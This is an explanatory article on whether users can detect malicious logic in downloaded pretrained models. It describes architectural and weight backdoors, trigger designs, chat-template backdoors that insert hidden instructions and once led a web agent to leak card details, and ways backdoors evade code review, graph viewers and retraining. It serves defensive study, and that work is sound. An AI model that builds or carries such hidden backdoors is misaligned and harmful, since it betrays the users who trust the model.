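# Supply-chain security of pretrained models: can users detect malicious logic in open-source components?

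## What a downloaded model contains and where malicious logic can sit

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that one party has trained and others download and reuse, mostly because training their own would cost far more. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, websites where anyone can publish and download models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

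A program's supply chain is everything in it that its makers took from someone else. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with one of those parts and waits for others to install it. Downloaded models are exposed to the same attack, and they are harder to inspect because they consist mostly of numbers instead of program text. Malicious logic is anything hidden in a model that serves an attacker. Whether users can detect it depends a good deal on where it sits.

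### The files on the user's disk

A developer can download a language model from Hugging Face with a single line of Python, using Transformers, the company's library for running models. The download is a folder of files. For *Kimi K2.7 Code*, one user's copy of a large coding model, the folder is listed as 595 GB in 87 files. Almost all of that is weights, the model's learned numbers. The configuration takes up 5.42 kB, the chat template 2.39 kB, and one of the Python files 10.6 kB. These three readable files make up roughly one part in thirty million of the download.

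The weights hold what the model learned in training, but nobody can usefully read them because they are numbers with no labels explaining what each one does. The file format also matters. Older models often come as pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when loaded. Newer ones mostly use safetensors, which *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes as a text header followed by raw numbers, with no executable logic.

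The configuration, usually a file named config.json, gives settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and anyone can read it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls it a "structural blueprint". *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) lists entries in such files that can load other files, contact websites or redirect the user to a different model.

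The architecture code specifies which operations the model applies to its input, and in what order. The Transformers library already includes this code for common designs, so Qwen publishes its small model Qwen3-0.6B with 1.5 GB of weights, a 726-byte configuration file and no code of its own. As Siddiq and colleagues explain, a settings file cannot express a new design feature such as a novel way of encoding word positions, so the publisher has to ship Python code with the weights. Transformers runs such code only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, users should do this only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. The code then runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Some publishers instead distribute a computation graph, which represents the same operations as a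 diagram of connected steps.

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered fragments that the model processes. Its files are readable text, but they are very long lists of fragments that few people would check line by line. A manipulated tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

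The chat template is a short script that turns the conversation so far into the exact text the model reads, marking who said what. It runs again at every message. The model needs it because a language model only continues a sequence of tokens and has no built-in notion of a conversation, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Most templates use Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states that users generally take the template for pure formatting and do not expect it to contain hidden conditions. However, a condition alone is not evidence of malicious logic, because conditions are normal in templates. For example, the Qwen-3 template, reproduced in part in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, checks whether the user has turned off the model's reasoning mode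 and, if so, inserts an empty reasoning block.

Sometimes the developer also downloads an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes an existing model's behaviour. The adapter is as unreadable as the weights it modifies.

If the full model is too large for a user's computer, she will look for a compressed copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer digits. Most of these copies use GGUF, a format that packs the settings, tokenizer, chat template and weights into one file. The template is still plain text, but to read it she has to extract it from a file of several gigabytes. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates.

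Malicious logic can act while a model loads or while it answers. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers first builds the model from its configuration and architecture code with random weights, then replaces those with the downloaded weights. Once the model is loaded, each message passes through the chat template, the tokenizer and the operations of the architecture code.

### Attacks on the computer and changes to the answers

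Code that attacks the computer is ordinary malware. It runs on the user's machine and steals passwords or gives the attacker remote access, and the model it came with may still work well. Logic that changes the model's answers needs no unauthorised program, because the model produces what the attacker wants when it runs as designed.

Chat templates show why the distinction matters for detection. In 2024 a security flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, let a malicious template execute code on the user's machine. The maintainers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Fogel and colleagues built templates that stay within those restrictions and only add hidden instructions to the text the model reads, so a fully patched system remains exposed to them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes the same point about weights, noting that safetensors and scanners for pickle files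 deal with code that runs during loading but do not examine how the loaded model behaves.

| Component | Can a person read it? | Can it attack the computer? | Can it change the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | If the file is a pickle | Yes |
| Architecture code | Yes, with knowledge of Python and model design | Yes, once the user allows it to run | Yes |
| Configuration | Yes | Through entries that load files or contact websites | By pointing to another model |
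| Tokenizer | In part; mostly long lists of fragments | Through Python code shipped with it | By splitting text differently |
| Chat template | Yes, in GGUF after extraction | Through a flaw in the program that runs it | Yes, by adding instructions |
| Adapter | No | If the file is a pickle | Yes, without touching the original weights |

The two harms combine when the model works as an agent that can browse, run commands or edit files on the user's behalf, because a manipulated answer then becomes an action. In one test by Fogel and colleagues, a web agent with a tampered template sent a shopper's (invented) card details to a server the researchers controlled.

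### Backdoors and triggers

Much of the malicious logic that changes a model's answers takes the form of a backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as a "hidden unauthorised functionality in a neural network" that the attacker can activate with a trigger to gain some control over the model. A trigger is a modification of the original input.

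In symbols, a clean model f gives the correct output y for an input x, so that f(x) = y. The attacker wants a model that still does this for ordinary inputs, but gives an output ŷ of the attacker's choosing once the trigger τ is added:

f(x ⊕ τ) = ŷ

The sign ⊕ stands for whatever operation adds the trigger to the input. Langford and colleagues give the example of a camera system that reads licence plates on a private road. A driver who wants to avoid detection publishes a model that reports a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate. The buyer can test the system on thousands of cars and find nothing wrong, because none of them carries the sticker. For a language model, the trigger can be an everyday phrase, such as "please answer precisely", which Fogel and colleagues used.

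An attacker puts a weight backdoor into the model's learned numbers by training or by editing them directly. An architectural backdoor is written into the architecture code or the computation graph, so it can survive even if the user retrains all the weights. The definition by Langford and colleagues covers only the neural network itself. A tampered chat template sits outside the network, but it also stays dormant until the trigger appears, and Fogel and colleagues call it a backdoor too. Malware in a pickle file usually isn't a backdoor in this sense, because it needs no trigger and can run every time someone loads the file.

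### Who can insert it

An impersonator publishes a harmful model under a name that resembles a popular one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) counts this among the known threats to hubs. Siddiq and colleagues describe a variant called the malicious fork, in which the attacker copies a harmless model, changes its code and presents the result as an improved version. Langford and colleagues also mention attackers who re-registered the names of earlier models, so that programs loading those models by name fetched the attacker's version.

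An attacker who steals a publisher's password or access token can replace files in the genuine repository instead of imitating it. The publisher's reputation and download count can then lead users to trust the replaced files. Siddiq and colleagues also include tampering along the way, for instance on a mirror site or in the local cache where the user's computer keeps earlier downloads. The original publisher may also be malicious or careless.

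Republishers are harder to judge because the ecosystem depends on them. Developers of large models typically release the full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed copies that people run at home. A malicious volunteer can take a good model, swap the chat template and upload the file again, without any access to the training process. An honest volunteer may also have to add logic. The publisher of *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a compressed copy of a language model, found that the original had no chat template because its developers had written that step in Python. The publisher adapted a template written by someone else, embedded it, and checked it against the original code in 28 cases, all of which matched byte for byte. Users of that copy therefore run a script that the original developers never released.

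A republisher can also pass on malicious logic without knowing it. Many uploads are fine-tuned copies, trained further for a special task, or merges, which combine the weights of several models. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that backdoored adapters can spread through merges and re-uploads. Nguyen and colleagues started from 16,977 models that a security database had flagged and traced 419 models fine-tuned from them. Because the database also flags models for unsafe file formats, that figure is better evidence of how far problems can spread than of how many attackers there are.

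### Four meanings of "detect"

Claims that users can or cannot detect malicious logic often talk past each other, since the word covers at least four different achievements:

- noticing unprompted, when a user who has no reason for suspicion sees that something is wrong;
- finding after a warning, when a reviewer who knows that a model may be malicious says whether it is;
- locating the exact part, so that someone can remove or disable it;
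- certifying that nothing is there, which means ruling out every backdoor and not just the familiar ones.

Suspecting that a file contains a backdoor, locating the backdoor, and establishing that the rest of the file is safe are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Langford and colleagues showed machine-learning practitioners the architecture code of various image classifiers, warned them that it might contain backdoors, and gave them two minutes to point out suspicious parts. Eight reviews concerned a backdoored version of GoogLeNet. In four of them the participant suspected a harmless part of the code, and in one the participant identified the backdoor. The reviewers therefore raised an alarm about the file in four or five of the eight reviews (the counts may overlap), but located the backdoor in only one. A developer acting on one of the wrong suspicions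 would have deleted harmless code and kept the backdoor. Even the correct answer would not have ruled out a second backdoor elsewhere in the file.

The detection rate of a reviewer or tool is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. If a scanner flags 15 of 20 malicious models and 10 of 200 clean ones, its detection rate is 75% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Judging performance requires both rates, because a scanner that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

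A company could compare the chat template in each downloaded GGUF file with the official one and flag any difference. Fogel and colleagues expect this to catch simple and partly disguised backdoors, but they consider it impractical at scale because organisations routinely edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, and the check would flag those edits too.

### Who should do the detecting

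In June 2025 Fogel and colleagues reported their template backdoors to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on one's own computer. Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing downloaded models and deciding whether to trust them. Hugging Face states in its documentation that it scans every repository for malware, but that users should still be careful with custom code.

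Researchers and companies have proposed several other, competing ways to divide the work. Some want people to read the architecture code and chat templates, which are plain text and short compared with the rest of the download. Others want hubs to scan files automatically, because thousands of models arrive every day and nobody can review them all by hand. A third group wants specialists to audit the weights, because neither reading them nor scanning the file shows what they do. Supporters of provenance, a verifiable record of who made a component, from what and how, want users to check a model's origin instead of searching its contents. Others expect some malicious logic to get through regardless, and would limit the damage by restricting what a running model can access. Complete detection may be impossible, since there is a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors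 cannot be found with realistic computing power.

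## The case for reading the code, and what a reader would have to find

The best argument for human review is that there is little to read. The definition of a standard neural network runs to hundreds or thousands of lines, according to Langford and colleagues, and most of it is in Python, which machine-learning practitioners use every day. Anyone can open a published file, and one reader who finds a backdoor in it can warn everyone else who uses it. The repair is also simple, because the developer can delete the malicious lines, which is not possible when the backdoor is in the model's weights.

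A reader can also narrow the search, because malicious code that reacts to a trigger has to read data in which the trigger is recognisable. Pixel values meet this condition, since the attacker knows in advance which numbers represent bright and dark pixels. The first trained layer turns the pixels into other numbers, whose meaning depends on the weights. If the user will train those weights herself, the attacker cannot know them when writing the code. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues explain in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) that after several such layers there is no way to tell whether the original image contained the trigger.

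Langford and colleagues turn this constraint into a procedure for reviewers. Data that an attacker can interpret without knowing the weights typically exist in only three places:

- the raw input;
- the output, where each position stands for a known class;
- frozen embeddings, which come from an already trained part of the network that the user leaves unchanged.

The reviewer traces where the code sends these data and checks that nothing interferes with them before they reach the trainable layers. She can skip the rest of the file, however long it is.

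The procedure is weaker for a pretrained model that someone uses exactly as downloaded. The code and the weights come from the same publisher, and a malicious publisher can study the finished model to learn what the trigger looks like in the middle of the network. A detector placed there would keep working unless the user trained the model further, which might break it. The three places are still a sensible start, but finding nothing there does not show that the rest of the code is safe.

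### The first architectural backdoor

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built their backdoor into AlexNet, an image classifier. They replaced a pooling layer near the end of the network, which averages neighbouring values to shrink the data, with one that also receives the original image through an added connection. Fixed arithmetic in the new layer measures each patch of three by three pixels for very bright pixels and for very dark ones, then multiplies the two results. A black-and-white checkerboard scores high on both measurements and gives a large product, while a plain white patch scores low on the second and gives a small one. The layer adds the product to its normal values, and a large product overwhelms the network's earlier calculations about the image.

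They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The best of 50 backdoored networks classified 80.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.4% for a network without a backdoor. When each image had a checkerboard in the corner, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as random guessing.

The backdoor survives retraining because training only adjusts learned weights, and the detector has none. The detector also outputs almost nothing on ordinary images, so training has nothing to correct. When the detector also reacted to ordinary training images, as it did in some of the designs that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried, the rest of the network could learn to cancel it out.

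To test whether the backdoors would survive retraining, the researchers discarded all the weights of several backdoored networks and trained the networks again on photographs of twelve celebrities. Two kinds of weight backdoor disappeared, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance. In the examples they show, the network labelled every face that had a checkerboard on it as Will Smith.

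A reader who knows what to look for has a fair chance of spotting this backdoor. The code contains a connection from the raw image to a layer near the end, followed by a run of exponentials that AlexNet does not need. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore proposed rejecting any architecture with such a direct connection from input to output. Their backdoor was also limited to recognising the checkerboard, and because it treated all classes alike, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave.

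### Twelve ways to build one

Langford and colleagues removed both limits. They built their detectors from logic gates, small units that combine yes-or-no values, and made the gates from arithmetic that neural networks already use. One type of gate, NAND, is enough to build any yes-or-no test. An attacker can therefore check for any chosen pattern of pixels, and the check gives the same result whatever the user trains the network to do.

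One of their constructions shows how the result of the check can take over the output. If f is the clean network and d is a detector that gives 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the backdoored network is

f\*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

The formula multiplies the output by 1 when the trigger is absent, which changes nothing, and by 0 when it is present, which gives every class a score of zero. Retraining cannot undo this, even on images that contain the trigger, because the network cannot learn from an output fixed at zero.

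According to Langford and colleagues, every architectural backdoor needs a detector, a path that carries the detector's signal through the network, and a point where the signal rejoins the normal calculation. A reviewer who could rule out any one of these would have ruled out the backdoor. Each part comes in several versions:

- The detector consists either of operations alone or of operations plus stored constants, such as a copy of the trigger.
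- The path can be separate from the network's own calculation, shared with it, or interleaved, which means that it repeatedly leaves and rejoins it.
- Where the signal rejoins, it can force an answer of the attacker's choice (a targeted attack) or merely spoil the answer (an untargeted one).

Combining two kinds of detector, three paths and two goals gives twelve types. The researchers built all twelve into ResNet18, another image classifier, and measured their drawbacks. Each cell in the table gives the figure for detectors made only of operations, followed by the figure for detectors with stored constants.

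| Path | Goal | Added lines of code | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Targeted | 7 / 8 | 6.0% / 4.6% |
| Separate | Untargeted | 6 / 9 | 5.4% / 4.3% |
| Shared | Targeted | over 100 / over 100 | 11,380% / 4.5% |
| Shared | Untargeted | 6 / 8 | 3.5% / 4.4% |
| Interleaved | Targeted | 20 / 16 | 7.7% / 6.2% |
| Interleaved | Untargeted | 22 / 15 | 8.0% / 6.4% |

Langford and colleagues report a median of 9 added lines and 5.4% more running time, but the medians of the twelve results in their table are 12 lines and 5.7%. A user would need a clean copy of the same network for comparison to notice a delay this small. The exception is the shared, targeted type without constants, which makes the network more than a hundred times slower.

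None of the twelve types reduced accuracy on clean images, and all of them worked every time the trigger appeared. When the researchers trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random starting point, the learned weights were bit-for-bit identical, so comparing them would reveal nothing. Less precise detectors, which react faintly to ordinary images, did leave a trace in some cases. The worst of them reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

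The location of the malicious lines matters more to a reader than their number. A separate path consists of six to nine lines, usually close together, that do something the network does not need. An interleaved path spreads its detector over several places, none of which has to look complete by itself. Langford and colleagues consider this kind potentially very difficult to detect.

Two backdoors from their user study show why a single rule is not enough. The first sits after the last layer of GoogLeNet, reads only the class scores, and reacts when they indicate the possible presence of features common to three particular classes. It has no added connection from the input, so the rule proposed by Bober-Irizar and colleagues would not flag it. The tracing procedure would cover it, because the output is one of the three places to check.

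The second one, in a network called SwinTransformer, relies on variable names that look identical on screen but contain Cyrillic or Coptic letters. A reader sees one variable, x, where the program has several. Software detects these letters more easily than a reader does. The code editor used in the study warned about them, and a simple text search would find them too.

### A backdoor in a vision-language model

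These experiments all used image classifiers, which are small by current standards. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, moved the idea to models that work with both images and text. Such a model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, h, that represents the input at that stage. Adding another list of numbers, s, can push the model toward a certain behaviour, such as refusing to answer. The attacker computes s beforehand from a few dozen examples and stores it in the model. At one layer, the backdoor then replaces h with

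h′ = h + s·T(x)

where T(x) is 1 if the trigger appears anywhere in the input x, and 0 if it does not.

Lists of two numbers can illustrate the effect, although real ones are far longer. Let h = (2, 1) and s = (−3, 4). For an ordinary question, T is 0, so h′ = (2, 1) + 0 × (−3, 4) = (2, 1), the same as in the clean model. If the question contains the trigger, T is 1, so h′ = (2, 1) + (−3, 4) = (−1, 5). All later layers then use this changed representation, and the model produces a different answer.

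As with the licence-plate camera, tests without the trigger do not reveal the malicious logic. T is always 0 in these tests, so the model performs the same calculation as the clean one and makes the same mistakes. In the experiments, accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same, but Qwen3-VL, one of the two models tested for refusals, refused every question that contained the trigger.

Ordinary tests can still catch a badly chosen trigger. In the refusal experiments, the trigger was the word "image", which people are likely to type when they try out a model that takes images as input. A refusal to describe a harmless photograph would be hard to miss. For models that generate images, the researchers instead chose a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like the Latin "o". A normal test set would almost never include that letter.

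In the files that Briglia and colleagues prepared for reviewers, about 10 to 15 lines in every 1,000 were malicious. With the tracing procedure, a reviewer can look for raw token numbers reaching a layer deep inside the network. The backdoor uses them there to compute T, by comparing the number of every input token with the stored number of the trigger. In Qwen3-VL this happened at layer 24, where the surrounding calculation works on h. A reviewer who follows the raw input through the code will reach this layer and can ask why it needs the token numbers. However, Briglia and colleagues wrote the addition in the style of the surrounding code to make it look like a legitimate part of the model, and nearly all their reviewers missed it even after a warning.

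### Aids to reading and their limits

Besides reading the Python code, a reviewer can inspect the computation graph, which viewers such as Netron draw as boxes and arrows. A separate path can then show up as a second line alongside the main network. JFrog, a software-security company, describes similar signs in *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*: hidden layers, routes that bypass important calculations, and branches that run only under certain conditions. However, Langford and colleagues point out that torchviz draws only the parts of a network that have learned parameters, so most architectural backdoors are missing from the picture. The vision-language backdoor likewise stores its list s outside the trainable parameters that users can inspect with such tools.

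The code a person reads may also differ from what the computer runs. Before deployment, a compiler often converts the architecture into a faster form, and a tampered compiler can insert a backdoor at that stage. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey, describes one such attack, ImpNet, which leaves no trace in the source code. Langford and colleagues therefore recommend checking the compiled graph after all optimisation. They consider this graph one of the clearest views of separate and interleaved paths, but an optimised graph is harder to relate to the code it came from.

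An adaptive attacker can also design a backdoor to evade this check. *ShadowLogic* inserted a backdoor into the computation graphs of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, and made the added logic resemble standard model functions. Childress and colleagues conclude that inspecting the graph may reveal obvious branches but often misses logic spread over several branches or inserted through a compiler.

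Some teams may prefer to forbid suspicious structures outright. A precise detector needs several fixed operations (ones without learned weights) in a row, so Langford and colleagues suggest banning any network in which fixed operations follow one another. The ban would cover the detector in the vision-language backdoor. Some legitimate designs also break the rule. Mish, a widely used activation function (a small formula applied between layers), is a stack of fixed operations, so a team that uses it would have to list it as an exception. How much work the ban causes depends on how many exceptions a team needs, and Langford and colleagues name only Mish.

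A narrower ban on known malicious patterns would cause fewer false alarms but protect much less. The researchers found 1,067 ways to build a NAND gate from four basic operations that work exactly, and 7,709 that work with a small error. The number grows exponentially as more operations are allowed, so nobody could list them all.

Software can prove certain things about a graph that a human reader could only judge by eye. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) shows that a malicious architecture can pass one user's data to another within the batch. It also presents a tool that traces the flow of information through the graph and can prove that the requests cannot affect each other. Such a proof rules out every backdoor of this type, including ones nobody has thought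 of yet, but not backdoors that act on a single user's request.

The tool also found more than 200 models on Hugging Face in which requests affect each other. This leak is a real flaw, but it is an unintended effect of dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to save computing time, and is not evidence of an attacker.

Reviewers face the same difficulty when they read graphs and code, because many honest networks look suspicious. Langford and colleagues say that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless network that detects objects in images, looks a lot like a backdoor. The code of MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, is full of unexplained fixed numbers, which would be a warning sign in most other software. Developers often let an automated search design such compact networks, and the results can be so irregular that no reader could say what each part is for. Bober-Irizar and colleagues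 expect backdoors in such networks to be much harder to spot by eye.

Comparing a downloaded file with the published design also does not establish whether the file contains a backdoor. Langford and colleagues note that the version of ResNet18 in PyTorch's model collection differs from the network in the original paper, and that a popular community version differs from both. A reviewer who treated every deviation as a possible backdoor would therefore have to investigate PyTorch's version too.

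## What happened when practitioners were asked to find the backdoor

Two research groups have tested whether machine-learning practitioners can find architectural backdoors by reading code. Langford and colleagues used image classifiers, and in 2026 Briglia and colleagues followed their method with vision-language models. In each study, participants first compared models and chose the one they preferred, without knowing that some contained a backdoor. The researchers then told them the code might contain one and asked them to look for it.

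### Choosing a model without a warning

Langford and colleagues recruited eleven people from a university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate, and five doctoral students in fields related to machine learning. The participants compared networks in pairs. They had one minute to read each network's Python code in PyCharm, a common code editor, then said which network they preferred and briefly why. The counts add up to 55 comparisons, or five per person, and 36 of these included a backdoored network.

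| Backdoored network | Clean alternative | Chose backdoored | Chose clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet | 3 | 7 |
| ConvNeXt | RegNet | 2 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | 3 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | VGG | 0 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | MNASNet | 0 | 7 |
| SwinTransformer | MaxViT | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | 24 |

Participants chose the backdoored network in 12 of 36 comparisons, or 33%, whereas random choice would give 50%. The backdoors may have put people off slightly, but the gap could also reflect strong preferences for particular architectures, since the two networks in each pair had different ones. When both networks were clean, all ten people who compared MobileNetV3 with ViT chose ViT. All seven who compared MNASNet with a backdoored MobileNetV2 chose MNASNet, and that preference may also have had little to do with security. Without that pair, participants chose the backdoored network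 in 12 of 29 comparisons, or 41%.

Participants mostly cited simplicity, coding style and familiarity as their reasons. One preferred a network because it did not use ReLU6, a standard activation function. Another disliked Kaiming normal, a standard method of setting a network's starting weights. In a few cases, a participant pointed to the malicious lines but quickly dismissed them, failing to recognise them as a backdoor.

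Briglia and colleagues asked participants to choose between a clean and an altered copy of the same model, which largely removed the effect of personal taste. The 14 participants were one master's student, ten doctoral students and three people from industry. Each received four files, containing the clean and altered code for two models. Qwen3-VL answers questions about images, and the researchers used BLIP to find images that match a text. Participants had 15 minutes to read the files, choose a version of each model and explain their choices.

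Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP, for a total of 18 of 28 choices (64%). Tossing a coin 28 times would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five, so the result does not show that backdoors attract people. Participants again cited style, as well as how the code imported other files, how modular it looked, and features that one version seemed to add. Some may have mistaken the malicious lines for an extra feature and liked the file more because of them.

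None of the 14 participants raised a security concern during those 15 minutes. With so small a sample, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. But together with the dismissed findings in the image-classifier study, it gives little reason to expect that someone reading model code for other purposes will notice a backdoor and report it.

### Searching after a warning

In the second part of their study, Langford and colleagues told participants what architectural backdoors do and that the networks might contain them. They then had two minutes per network to point out anything suspicious. Participants completed 55 reviews, 30 of backdoored networks and 25 of clean ones.

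| Backdoored network | Reviews | Backdoor found | Harmless part suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 17 |

The totals in this table are the sums of the rows. The February 2024 preprint gives 10 and 19 instead, although the percentage next to the 10 (36.66%) matches 11 of 30. Its text also says backdoors were found in "10 out of 55 cases", but 25 of those cases were reviews of clean networks, which had no backdoor to find. Langford and colleagues published the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, but all the counts here come from the preprint.

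Participants found the backdoor in 37% of the reviews where there was one. They also suspected something in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean networks, a false-positive rate of 40%. A participant had to point to the backdoor itself to count toward the 37%, while any suspicion counted toward the 40%, so the two figures don't show that the reviewers did worse than chance.

A fair comparison counts every review in which participants suspected anything, right or wrong. For backdoored networks, that was between 18 and 24 of 30 reviews (60% to 80%), compared with 40% for clean ones. The figure is a range because the row counts don't show how often the same person suspected both the backdoor and a harmless part. Participants may have had some ability to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, but the clean networks were different architectures, and some drew far more suspicion than others. Participants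 suspected something in only one of six reviews of VGG, a fairly simple design, but in three of four reviews each of ShuffleNetV2 and RegNet.

Most of what participants suspected was harmless. If each entry counts as one suspicion, 27 of the 38 suspicions (71%) were mistaken. The preprint gives a "misidentification rate" of 74%, apparently from the same calculation with its own totals, 29 of 39. When participants did find a backdoor, they had little confidence in their answer about half the time.

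### How precise the 37% is

A confidence interval shows which true detection rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For a share p out of n reviews, a common version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 11/30 and n = 30, the interval runs from about 22% to 54%. The first figure would mean that a warned reviewer misses nearly four backdoors in five, and the second that she finds more than half.

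Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the 30 reviews as independent. Only eleven people carried them out, so one person who is good at reading code can contribute several successes. If the 30 reviews contained only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval would run from 17% to 61%.

The six backdoors also differed widely in difficulty. Participants found those in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 in 8 of 11 reviews, but the other four in only 3 of 19. The average would probably have been higher if more people had reviewed ConvNeXt and fewer had reviewed GoogLeNet. The 37% therefore reflects this mix of backdoors and should not be taken as a general detection rate for human reviewers.

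Only one of six reviewers identified the backdoor in SwinTransformer, even though PyCharm displayed a warning about the lookalike letters on which the backdoor depends. Among people who had not been warned about backdoors, four of the five who compared this network with a clean alternative preferred SwinTransformer.

Langford and colleagues write that their sample is too small for meaningful statistical inference and that readers should treat the results as anecdotal evidence. They covered many architectures, with few reviews of each, to show that such backdoors fit into very different networks.

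### The harder test with vision-language models

Briglia and colleagues then gave their participants a general description of code that acts only when a trigger appears, and five more minutes to look through the same four files for suspicious lines. One of the 14 found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and none found the one in BLIP. That is one detection in 28 reviews, or about 4%. The Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 18%, again on the doubtful assumption that a person's two reviews are independent.

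| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11, from one university department | 14, from two university departments and industry |
| Models | Image classifiers | Vision-language models |
| Choice before the warning | Two different architectures | Clean and altered copies of one model |
| Time before the warning | 1 minute per network | 15 minutes for four files |
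| Time after the warning | 2 minutes per network | 5 minutes for four files |
| Backdoored version chosen | 12 of 36 | 18 of 28 |
| Backdoor found after the warning | 11 of 30 | 1 of 28 |

The studies differed in too many ways to tell what caused the drop from 37% to 4%. One possible cause is that participants had less time after the warning. They had five minutes for four files, or 75 seconds per file, although they had already spent almost four minutes on each. The models may also have contributed, since vision-language models combine several interacting modules and are harder to follow than image classifiers. How the answers were collected may have mattered too. Langford and colleagues had participants talk to an interviewer while they read, which may have encouraged them to mention weak guesses they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

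Participants in the vision-language study had a clean copy of each model next to the altered one, so a line-by-line comparison would have narrowed the search to the small part that differed. Thirteen of the 14 still did not find a backdoor. Either they did not compare the copies this way, or they looked at the added lines and considered them harmless. The second explanation would fit the first part of the study, where participants mentioned apparent extra features as a reason for their choice.

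### What people suspected instead

Participants in the image-classifier study most often suspected a harmless piece of MobileNetV2 code that downloaded pretrained weights from a Dropbox link. The second most common suspect was a short passage that rescales an image's colours with fixed numbers such as 0.229 and 0.485. Participants also often suspected the code that sets a network's starting weights, function arguments, and random number generators.

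Langford and colleagues grouped the wrong suspicions by type. Participants suspected common techniques they didn't know, unexplained numbers, options to load weights from a link, and lines that set a fixed seed for the random number generator. They also suspected conditions, loops and nested function calls that were hard to trace.

Langford and colleagues think participants may have been applying good habits from ordinary software development. In machine-learning code, however, unexplained numbers and downloads from private folders are common, so a reviewer who reports every instance will mostly report harmless code. They expect developers to ignore warnings about unexplained numbers for as long as the industry relies on such numbers.

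Several of the practitioners' suspicions did point to real weaknesses. Weights downloaded from someone else's link can contain a backdoor, and an attacker who gains control of the address can replace the file later. Other researchers have used image rescaling to attack models. A company might well want a reviewer to report such weaknesses, and might then move the weights to its own server.

In the vision-language study, several participants likewise marked standard operations or unfamiliar building blocks as suspicious. Briglia and colleagues conclude that reviewers rely on how familiar and readable the code is. An attacker can make malicious code look familiar and readable by copying the style of the surrounding file, as the researchers did.

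### Objections to the studies

Both samples were small, so a larger study could find a higher or a lower detection rate. In the vision-language study, one more success would have doubled the detection rate, so the result is best read as evidence that most practitioners in a group can miss a well-integrated backdoor.

The short reading times, on the other hand, probably made the results worse than they would be in a careful review. Two minutes are not enough to trace data through a whole network definition. The participants with the vision-language models had 20 minutes in total, most of which passed before they knew what to look for. A company about to build a product on a model could give an engineer a whole day, but neither study shows how much the extra time would help.

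Most participants were students. Professional security auditors would probably do better, but neither study tested them separately. The people who download models are usually not auditors, though. A doctoral student in machine learning may be better prepared to question an unusual layer than a web developer who adds an image classifier to an app.

Some related evidence comes from studies of poisoned training data, in which an attacker hides triggers in the code examples used to train a programming model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) tested three software engineers with at least four years of Python experience, who first received an explanation of poisoning and backdoors. They found it significantly harder to identify poisoned examples from the study's own attack than from two simpler methods. The experiment did not compare engineers with students, but it indicates that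 even experienced programmers' ability to detect a trigger depends on how well the attacker has blended it into the code.

Better instruction may not help much if it remains general. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), participants with no previous knowledge of backdoors sorted code snippets into clean and poisoned ones; 25% contained a trigger. Some participants were taught about backdoors in image models and others about backdoors in language models, where triggers are text and therefore closer to code. The second group did only slightly better. Both of these studies used short code examples rather than the definition of a whole network, so they bear on the question only indirectly.

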